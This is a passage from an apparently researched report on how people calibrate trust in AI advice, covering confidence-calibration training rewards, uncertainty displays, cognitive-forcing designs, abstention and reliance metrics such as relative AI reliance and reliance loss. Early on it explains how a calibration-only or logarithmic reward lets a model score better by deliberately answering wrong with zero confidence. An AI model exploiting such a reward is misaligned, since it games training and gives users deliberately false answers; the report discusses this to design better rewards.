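| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
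| 50% | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

Stating 90% instead of 50% improves the model's score by 0.24 if the answer is right and worsens it by 0.56 if the answer is wrong. Stating 90% therefore improves the expected score only if the answer has more than a 70% chance of being right.

To see why honesty is the best policy, let *p* be the real chance that an answer is right. The average reward is:

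*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the average reward is highest when the model states its real chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%. When the model states its real chance, the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

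The reward needs both parts. With the Brier part alone, a model that honestly reported 70% confidence would score −0.21 on average, but it could score a perfect 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could encourage this.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest estimates get the best average score, but some other proper scoring rules would also bring the trick back. One popular rule uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened as the penalty, which therefore has no upper limit. Suppose the best answer to a hard question has an even chance of being right. A model that gave this answer and honestly reported 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 for uncertainty, leaving −0.19. It would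 do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including some on trivia, science and mathematics.

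| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. The model's stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time with the new reward, compared with 50% with the usual reward, which is no better than chance.

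Asking a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than the new training did. When Damani and colleagues gave this prompt to the model with the usual training, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the new training had an error of 0.09 even without the extra reasoning.

The results were weaker on unfamiliar questions, where stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). The model could also give high confidence to contradictory answers when researchers asked it the same question several times. These are serious limits for a general-purpose chatbot, because people often ask it questions unlike those in its training. A hospital that uses a tool for one well-tested task is more likely to get useful confidence estimates.

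### Is calibration what a decision-maker needs?

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, argue that researchers have overrated calibration. They consider a model trustworthy for a class of decisions if no other model would let the decision-maker do better. They show that a model meets this standard if it ranks cases correctly from least to most likely, even if all its probabilities are wrong.

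The 100-question assistant, which was right on 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, helps to explain this. If it states 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but users who believe it accept everything, as Ana did, and finish with 10 points. If it instead states 60% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, both figures are badly wrong, but a user who learns to accept answers at 60% and check those at 55% finishes with 42 points.

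Vashistha and Farahi found the same pattern in a simulation with 400 data sets of 15,000 cases each. They compared an ideal model with one that ranked cases correctly but was badly calibrated, and one that was calibrated but deliberately poor. At its best, the model that ranked cases correctly did about as well as the ideal model, while the calibrated one consistently did worse. Their proof covers decisions for which the best policy is a cut-off, such as treating every patient who scores above a certain level.

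Someone still has to find the cut-off, which users can work out from the stakes alone if the probabilities are calibrated. In the 100-question example, where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, the cut-off is two-thirds. If the scores are badly calibrated, users also need records of how often answers at each score were right, and collecting those records is a way of calibrating the scores. A newcomer who took the 60% and 55% figures at face value would check everything and finish with no points.

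An experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026) includes an extreme version of this problem, an AI that was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Its reports were useful only to someone who knew that the relationship between confidence and accuracy was reversed.

Scores can also rank cases correctly within each of two groups but not between them. Vashistha and Farahi say that a decision-maker then has to know the groups. If the X-ray tool's scores for the two scanners weren't comparable, the doctor would need a separate cut-off for each.

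Their argument is strongest for automated decisions, where an engineer can set the cut-off from past data. A doctor deciding how much to trust a single answer needs calibration too, especially if her stakes differ from her colleagues'. But good ranking should come first, because engineers can often recalibrate scores afterwards. If the model gives every answer the same score, recalibration won't help a user pick out the wrong ones.

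### Putting confidence into words

Users rarely see a language model's internal estimate of its own uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty in their answers, so people may rely on answers that are wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much information users miss. They gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, gave a version of GPT-4o trivia questions, and recorded the models' internal confidence in their answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read the questions with the models' answers and explanations, but not the internal confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

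| Model | How often the model's internal confidence was higher for a right answer than a wrong one | The same for people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

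In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident when the wording was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore raise users' confidence just by lengthening the model's explanations, much as a warmer tone can raise their trust.

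The experiment had paired every question with every kind of wording, so the researchers could then look at only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since nobody in the study used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The benefit might be larger in practice if users learned that the wording was informative.

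Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it didn't improve the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. When they rejected its answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected one was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful only if people have a better option than guessing. The doctor can read the X-ray herself or ask a radiologist, but a patient with the same warning may have no way to act on it.

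### Ranges, blurs and highlighted words

Designers can also show uncertainty with numbers or pictures, and the effects on trust vary. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) reports an experiment with maps rather than AI. Some participants saw maps with crisp data points, while others saw nearly identical maps that blurred the less reliable estimates. People consistently rated the blurred maps as less trustworthy. Lower ratings might be an improvement if people had trusted the crisp maps too much, but a designer who wanted the highest ratings would have reason to hide the uncertainty.

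Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, report the opposite effect among 51 gig drivers, who use their own cars to carry passengers or deliver food. The drivers used an AI tool over time that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn. The researchers tested four designs:

- An average estimate for the week.
- An average estimate for each day.
- A range for the week, with pessimistic, average and optimistic figures.
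- The same range, with wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

Every design also showed estimates for each hour, which were ranges in the last two.

Chen and colleagues report that ranges raised trust, although they had expected them to lower it by drawing attention to possible errors. Drivers' trust also depended on how accurate they thought the estimates were, which may help explain the difference from the maps. A driver who earns $520 after seeing an estimate of $600 has seen the tool make a mistake, but if the estimate was $450 to $750, it was correct. People looking at a map have no result to compare it with. This explanation is speculative, and 51 drivers is a small number for comparing four designs.

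The study also found that daily estimates and the more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it. This would help if the schedules were good and the drivers too suspicious, but if the schedules were poor, it would lead drivers to rely on bad advice.

The level of detail in uncertainty displays matters for language models too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing people uncertainty about individual tokens, about relations within an answer, and about the whole answer. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Perhaps the unmarked words looked safe by comparison. The other two methods made people less confident in their own final answers.

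When the display showed uncertainty about relations, people also clicked on fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying more on the AI. They seem to have used the uncertainty information instead of checking for themselves. This would save time if the information were well calibrated, but it is risky if the model gives wrong answers with high confidence.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations of a model's answers may help users spot bad reasoning. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that explanations can make people rely more on AI without improving the decisions they make with it. An explanation's value also depends on how much effort it takes to use.

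An explanation is most useful when it is easier to check than the answer. If the X-ray tool outlines the cloudy patch that led it to report pneumonia, the doctor can look there and perhaps see that it is only the shadow of a rib. If the tool writes a paragraph about the texture of both lungs, she has to examine the whole image to check it, and a busy doctor may be impressed and not check. Sources have a similar problem, because a link helps only if someone opens it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they don't support the answer well.

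Explanations can still help people compare systems. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) tested a visual explanation of two models, one designed to be more uncertain than the other. Participants trusted the more uncertain model less, rating it 3.51 on average against 2.91 for the other, on a scale where lower numbers meant more trust. In Lee and See's terms, this is evidence of resolution, because trust varied with the quality of the model. It doesn't show that participants could tell which of a single model's answers were wrong, which the doctor needs to do once her hospital has chosen a tool.

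### Making people think first

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, try to stop people from accepting advice automatically, for example by delaying the advice, asking users to answer first, or giving a hint instead of a solution. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three designs meant to make people think harder about a language model's advice. About 400 people answered difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again.

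One group saw the ordinary advice. The second also saw a short disclaimer reminding them to verify it. The third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument or calculation that left out the answer, so they had to work it out.

The researchers deliberately made half the advice on the logic questions wrong. The first two columns below give their results for cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last two give this report's own calculations of how often people would choose correctly between their answer and the advice if the advice were right in half or nine-tenths of those cases and people behaved the same way.

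| Design | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct choices if half the advice is right | Correct choices if nine-tenths is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting and the unstated answer both reduced over-reliance by making people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. But people also seemed to follow less of the right advice, although this drop was not statistically significant. A company that measured only how often users accepted mistakes would consider both designs a success, but if the advice were usually right, the designs could lead to worse decisions than ordinary advice.

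Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and only on the logic questions. This result could easily be chance, because its p-value was 0.04 and the study tested three designs on two tasks with several measures. The researchers suspect that people would learn to ignore a disclaimer that appeared on every answer, much as operators ignore frequent false alarms.

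None of the designs significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad when they estimated the contents of the jars. Leaving the answer unstated again reduced reliance in general. When any move towards the advice is counted as reliance, people's rejection of bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, but their use of good advice fell from 91% to 67%. This design also made people spend much longer on the advice. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

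Everyone in the study, including the group that saw ordinary advice, answered alone before seeing the advice. The study therefore measured what the three designs added to thinking first, and it may underestimate their effect on people who go straight to a chatbot. People still made many mistakes after thinking first. On the logic questions, they were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing the advice, but they would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. On average, they also became more confident after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided correctly.

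### Declining to answer

If a system declines to answer when its confidence is low, users don't have to interpret a percentage. Suppose the 100-question assistant answers the 60 easy questions and declines the 40 hard ones. Ana, who accepts every answer, now finishes with 42 points instead of 10. She is no better at judging the assistant, but she no longer sees the answers she would have been wrong to accept.

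The assistant also withholds the 16 right answers it would have given to hard questions. If a wrong answer subtracted only half a point, withholding answers would leave Ana with 51 points instead of 55. The developer has to choose a cut-off without knowing each user's stakes, or let users set their own. Either way, the method works only if the model's confidence can separate its better answers from its worse ones.

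The usual training reward discourages declining, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. Damani and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason often made them worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. Their own reward doesn't teach a model to decline either. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right and the model states its confidence as 10%, answering still earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than declining would. The developer can afterwards set a confidence level below which the model declines, and accurate confidence estimates make it easier to choose a sensible level.

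### Teaching users about the system

Telling people how reliable a system is can correct under-trust as well as over-trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a military system that helped people identify targets. Participants who knew its reliability trusted and used it more than those who didn't.

Telling people about a system's overall record doesn't help them much with individual answers, so researchers have also tried helping them judge its stated confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who received such help were better at noticing when an AI was overconfident or underconfident. When the AI was underconfident, 76% of them recognised this, significantly more than among participants who didn't get the help.

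The help also lowered participants' trust. With an overconfident AI, their average rating for trust in its overall ability fell from 5.22 to 4.21, which was probably an improvement. But trust also fell when the AI was underconfident. An underconfident system is right more often than its percentages indicate, so users should doubt the percentages but rely on its answers more. Participants may have concluded that a system with one fault was worse in general. Better help would explain how to adjust the percentages, for example by telling users that answers marked 60% are right about 80% of the time.

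### When the model changes

What users learn about a system can become false when its developer updates it. Carl accepts the 100-question assistant's easy answers and checks its hard ones, which earns him 42 points. An update raises its overall accuracy from 70% to 81%, but it now gets 45 of the 60 easy questions right (75%) and 36 of the 40 hard ones (90%). If Carl keeps his old habits, his score falls to 15, because he accepts 15 wrong answers to easy questions and still checks the hard ones, where the assistant has improved. Once he learns to accept both kinds of answer, he earns 43.

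If the assistant had stated calibrated confidence with each answer and Carl had relied on it, he could have adjusted immediately. But the developer would have to measure calibration again, because a constant or cut-off that suited the old model may not suit the new one. Users who have learned that an overconfident model's "90%" means 75% will also trust it too little after an update makes its figures accurate, unless someone tells them about the change.

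Users may not be able to tell from experience alone whether a system has changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to give feedback to a simulated system that found objects in images. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others corrected the boxes it had drawn. The researchers led some people to believe that the system was learning from their feedback, although it never changed. On average, participants thought the system was getting worse, and believing that it was learning had no significant effect on their trust or on how accurate they thought it was.

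When the researchers repeated the experiment with a system that identified the topic of a text, people thought it was getting better, although its accuracy again stayed constant. In the image task, people who corrected the boxes also trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers, perhaps because fixing mistakes made the mistakes more memorable. Correcting the system had no such effect in the text task, where people adjusted a list of relevant words and there was often no single right choice.

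If people see changes in a system that hasn't changed, a developer can't count on them to recognise a real change. A notice that the tool had "improved" would not have helped Carl either, since he needed to know that the assistant had become worse at easy questions and much better at hard ones. The developer could have told him this by testing both versions on the same questions and reporting where the new one did worse and where it did better.

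## How can anyone test whether users' trust is appropriate?

Developers may add warnings or confidence figures to a system to make users' trust more appropriate. To test whether these additions work, researchers have to measure how much users trust the system and how much trust it merits, and they need a rule for comparing the two. They disagree about how to do all three, and a design can look successful by one measure and useless by another.

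### Asking users

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The most common questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automation, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues thought that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into a single score.

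Researchers who study AI usually change the wording, for example from "the system" to "the AI", and rarely check whether the scale still works. To check, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot made errors such as answering that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

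The scale easily distinguished a working chatbot from a failing one. The working chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the failing one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. But the results gave little support for using a single score. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding how many underlying attitudes best explain a pattern of answers. A model with one attitude fitted the data poorly, and a model with two, trust and distrust, fitted much better, though it still missed one of the study's thresholds for a good fit. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original research, so people who trusted a system more did not always distrust it correspondingly less.

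Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two scores separately. Suppose a newcomer to chatbots has no strong opinion of them and averages 2 on the trust items and 1.2 on the distrust items. An experienced user trusts the same chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references, and averages 5 for trust and 5.4 for distrust. If a researcher reverses the distrust ratings and averages all the ratings, both people score 4, even though one has no strong opinion and the other has a well-informed, mixed one.

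The two factors may only reflect how the questions were worded. People sometimes misread or skim negatively worded questions, which can make their answers to those questions cluster together regardless of topic. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think earlier theories of distrust give good reasons for keeping the two scores separate.

Neither score shows whether someone's trust is appropriate. The working chatbot made no mistakes and got 4.57 out of 7 for trust. That could be too low for a flawless record, or it could be sensible caution about a chatbot that had answered only a few easy questions. A questionnaire can show that trust falls when a system gets worse, which is useful in the test for warranted trust. To find out whether trust is at the right level, researchers can ask people how many answers in 100 they expect the system to get right, although this doesn't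 measure their willingness to depend on it.

The participants also had nothing at stake, because they were watching someone else's chatbot and someone else's car. People may answer differently when they would bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Watching what users do

Researchers can instead observe how often people accept a system's advice or change their minds after seeing it. This measures reliance, which only partly matches what people report. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was only 0.425, so these reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who used the AI's explanations more also tended to report more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended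 to report less, perhaps because they preferred to check for themselves.

Many studies count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that this can count people as following advice they ignored. If a doctor already thinks a patient has pneumonia and her tool agrees, her final diagnosis matches the tool's even if she ignored it. The researchers therefore ask people to answer once alone and again after seeing the advice, and count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's.

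### Documenting what the system merits

The other half of the test concerns the system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, sets out what evaluators should document so that users can decide how far to trust a system. An expert who knows the system first specifies the user and the task, then rates the system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. The requirements for level 3 are roughly as follows.

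| Dimension | What level 3 requires |
|---|---|
| Performance | Systematic tests on the user's own kind of task, with at least one measure of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Systematic measurements of several kinds of bias and robustness, and advice to users on when the system is suitable |
| Transparency | Users who understand roughly how the system works, and developers who have studied this systematically |
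| Safety and security | Tested protection against misuse, known sources of training data, and no access to users' inputs for untrusted parties |
| Usability | A tested interface, with thorough training and documentation |

Level 4 requires more, including a measurement of how well the person and the system do the user's job together. A system must meet every requirement for a level to reach it.

Steinmetz and colleagues rated ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, as a source of answers about nuclear science for an analyst who checks whether countries comply with non-proliferation agreements. ChatGPT got 3 for usability, 1 for transparency and 2 for everything else. It had done well on general science questions, but the researchers knew of only one public set of nuclear science questions, which contained 100. They also rated PhaseNet, a model that detects earthquake waves in sensor data. It got 3 for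 performance because it found about 80% of the signals, give or take 5 percentage points, in tests on Italian data. It got only 1 for usability because using it takes programming skills.

A high rating for performance means that evaluators know how well the system performs, though it may perform poorly. The weather app that is no better than a coin toss could get a high rating. This is reasonable in a method meant to help people calibrate their trust, since they need to know about a bad record as much as a good one. But it also means that a hospital shouldn't use the ratings to decide which of two tools is better.

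The ratings also don't produce a number to compare with a user's trust, and Steinmetz and colleagues admit that some of the criteria are subjective. They demonstrate the method on two systems but don't test whether people who see the ratings then trust those systems more appropriately.

### Two reliance rates

Suppose Ines, a trainee doctor, examines 100 difficult X-rays and decides whether each one shows pneumonia. She then sees a tool's answer and can change her mind. (The figures are invented.)

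| First answers | Cases | What Ines does after seeing the tool's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines wrong, tool right | 40 | Switches in 30 | 30 |
| Ines right, tool wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 8 | 8 |
| Both right | 30 | Keeps her answer | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Ines would have been right 50 times alone, and the tool was right 70 times. With its help she is right 68 times.

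Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the user switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right. Ines did so in 30 of 40 such cases, or 75%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the user keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. Ines did so in 8 of 20 such cases, or 40%.

The older method gives different results. The tool was right in 70 cases and Ines's final answer agreed with it in 60 of them, so she seems to have followed right advice 86% of the time. But in half of those 60 cases she had given the same answer before she saw the advice. The tool was wrong in 30 cases and she rejected its answer in 8, or 27%. This figure counts ten mistakes as reliance on the tool, although she had made them before she saw its advice.

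The two rates have to be read together, because a user who always ignored the tool would have a self-reliance rate of 100%, and one who always followed its advice would have an AI-reliance rate of 100%. Ines switches to the tool's answer in 75% of the disagreements in which it is right and in 60% of those in which it is wrong. The difference of 15 percentage points is a simple measure of how well she tells the tool's right answers from its wrong ones, and it is small.

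Schemmer and colleagues used the rates in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

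The highlighting made people more willing to switch to correct advice, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05). It had no clear effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. Trust ratings hardly changed, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

Without highlighting, people in the study by Schemmer and colleagues seem to have resisted most advice, good and bad. They held firm against wrong advice 71.9% of the time and switched to it 28.1% of the time, and they switched to right advice only slightly more often, at 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues concluded from the 71.9% that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. With highlighting, the gap between those rates grew from 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, which is better evidence that the explanations helped.

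Other experiments have found that explanations can make people follow an AI more without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but they held firm against wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice only 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without them. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise a score of this kind.

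Researchers also disagree on what to call the results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes three main ways to classify the same behaviour. When Ines replaces a wrong answer with the tool's right one, this is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. The review found little research on which scheme is most valid.

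Schemmer and colleagues also propose calling reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Ines fails this test because she scores 68 with the tool, which scores 70 alone. The participants in the hotel experiment failed too. The standard makes sense when the person and the AI each have information the other lacks, but it becomes impossible to meet as the AI approaches perfection. If the tool were right about all 100 X-rays, Ines could do no better than follow it every time, but her reliance would still not count as appropriate.

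### Does she rely too much, or in the wrong cases?

Ines's results conflict on whether she relies on the tool too much or too little. She would have scored 70 by always following it, which suggests she should rely on it more. But 12 of her mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and only 10 from rejecting right advice, which suggests she should rely on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that the usual definition of appropriate reliance often leads to this contradiction. They resolve it by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases.

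The method compares the real user with an ideal one who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. Suppose that Ines can see which scanner took each image and that her 60 disagreements with the tool divide as follows.

| Scanner | Disagreements | Tool right | Ines right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Portable | 24 | 8 | 16 |

Four scores are needed:

- The *baseline* is the better of the two scores that Ines and the tool would get alone, which is 70.
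- The *benchmark* is the ideal user's score. She follows the tool on the main scanner's images and Ines's first answers on the portable scanner's, so she gets 32 + 16 right, plus the 30 on which both were right. Her score is 78.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best score for an ideal user who has to follow the tool as often as Ines does. Ines follows it in 42 of the 60 disagreements, so this user has to accept its answer on six portable images as well as all 36 main ones. She can expect to score 76.
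- Ines's own score is 68.

Guo and colleagues then define two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Ines's reliance loss is (78 − 76) / 8 = 0.25, and her discrimination loss is (76 − 68) / 8 = 1. She follows the tool slightly too often, in 70% of disagreements when 60% would be best, but she loses only 2 points that way and 8 by following it in the wrong cases. A general warning to be more sceptical would therefore help her much less than a note that the tool performs poorly with the portable scanner.

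The result depends on what the ideal user could have known. If that user could foresee which answer was right on every image, the benchmark would be 90 and Ines would lose 20 points through imperfect discrimination instead of 8. In many real experiments each case is unique, so researchers can't be sure how much a perfectly rational person could have learned from it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two benchmarks. One treats every outcome as predictable, which overestimates what that person could have learned, and the other groups similar cases, which underestimates it.

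They applied the method to three earlier experiments, with these results:

- In a 2019 study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from combining their answers with its own. The experiment was a poor place to look for good teamwork.
- In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. The researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on the AI too often, but that this did very little harm. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination.
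- In a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's relied on it to a more appropriate degree, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it.

The third result matters for the tests because measuring Schemmer's rates requires people to answer alone first, which may change how they rely on the AI. A hospital that tested its doctors this way might find better reliance than on an ordinary day, when the tool's answer is already on the screen.

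Guo's method also assumes that the user chooses either her own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit estimates such as a house price, where she might settle on a figure in between. And it can't show whether Ines misjudges the tool or herself. If she overestimates her own skill on images from the main scanner, more information about the tool may not help.

### What participants need to know

Since a sensible decision can turn out badly, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should judge people's decisions against the best choice available to them at the time. This is possible only if participants could have worked out that choice. They need to know how the researchers will score their answers. They also need some idea of how often each outcome occurs and how the AI's advice relates to it, which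 they could get from a set of past cases with known outcomes.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to support that conclusion.

In the earlier 100-question example, which answers users should accept depended on the penalty for accepting a wrong one. A participant who doesn't know the penalty might assume it is small and accept every answer. A researcher who applies a larger penalty would then diagnose over-trust, even though the participant had only misunderstood the rules.

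The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues meets half of this standard. Participants knew they would earn 12 cents for each right answer, but nobody told them how accurate the AI was, and they got feedback on only two practice reviews. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half. Schemmer and colleagues saw "a severe share of under-reliance" in the results. But it is hard to say how much reliance would have been reasonable for people who didn't know these accuracy rates, especially since participants were slightly more accurate alone than the AI was on these reviews.

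Someone could object that real users don't know these things either. A doctor seldom sees a table of her tool's past results, and no one gives her a point value for a missed case of pneumonia. An experiment that supplies this information may be easier to interpret but less like her job, which is the kind of simplification that Benk and Sokol criticise. Hullman is still right that an experiment with vague instructions can describe what people do but can't show that they reasoned badly.

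### Do people and AI do better together?

The simplest test measures only results, not trust. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) followed with an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, and a difference of 0.5 is medium-sized.

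| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

Ines's results follow the same pattern. The tool helps her a great deal, but she would do even better if she always followed it. The larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the margins of error on the two figures overlap.

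In the 2024 analysis, combining people with AI produced gains when the people were better at the task and losses when the AI was better. Poor discrimination could explain this pattern, since people who are better than the AI may notice its errors more easily, while people who are worse may overrule it when they shouldn't. But the totals can't confirm this explanation, because reliance loss and discrimination loss would both lower them.

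The newer analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. If a hospital gave the tool the main scanner's images and Ines the portable ones, she would not have to judge the tool's answers. Combinations also improved more on people's unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. These comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments that used explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

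The 2026 figures warrant some caution. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI also tested the AI alone, so the finding that people working with AI do worse than the better of the two working alone rests on a small part of the evidence.

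### Rare mistakes, long tasks and months of use

These tests become harder to run as AI improves, because researchers can measure whether people resist wrong advice only when the AI is wrong. A tool that is right 98% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If a doctor alone would have got 16 of those right, her self-reliance rate depends on only 16 cases. Even with 20 cases, Ines's rate is uncertain. She held firm in 8 of them, which is consistent with a true rate from about 22% to 61%.

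Researchers often solve this by adding mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they chose reviews that their AI would get wrong. But participants may notice that the AI is unreliable and become more careful than they would be with the real product. The experiment then measures whether people can handle an unreliable tool, although the greater danger in practice may be that they stop checking a reliable one.

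These tests don't fit long tasks. Schemmer's rates and Guo's losses are both defined for a person who answers first and then chooses between two answers. A programmer who asks an AI agent to spend a day building an app has no app of her own to compare with the result. She may keep most of the agent's work, rewrite some of it, and miss a fault that appears weeks later.

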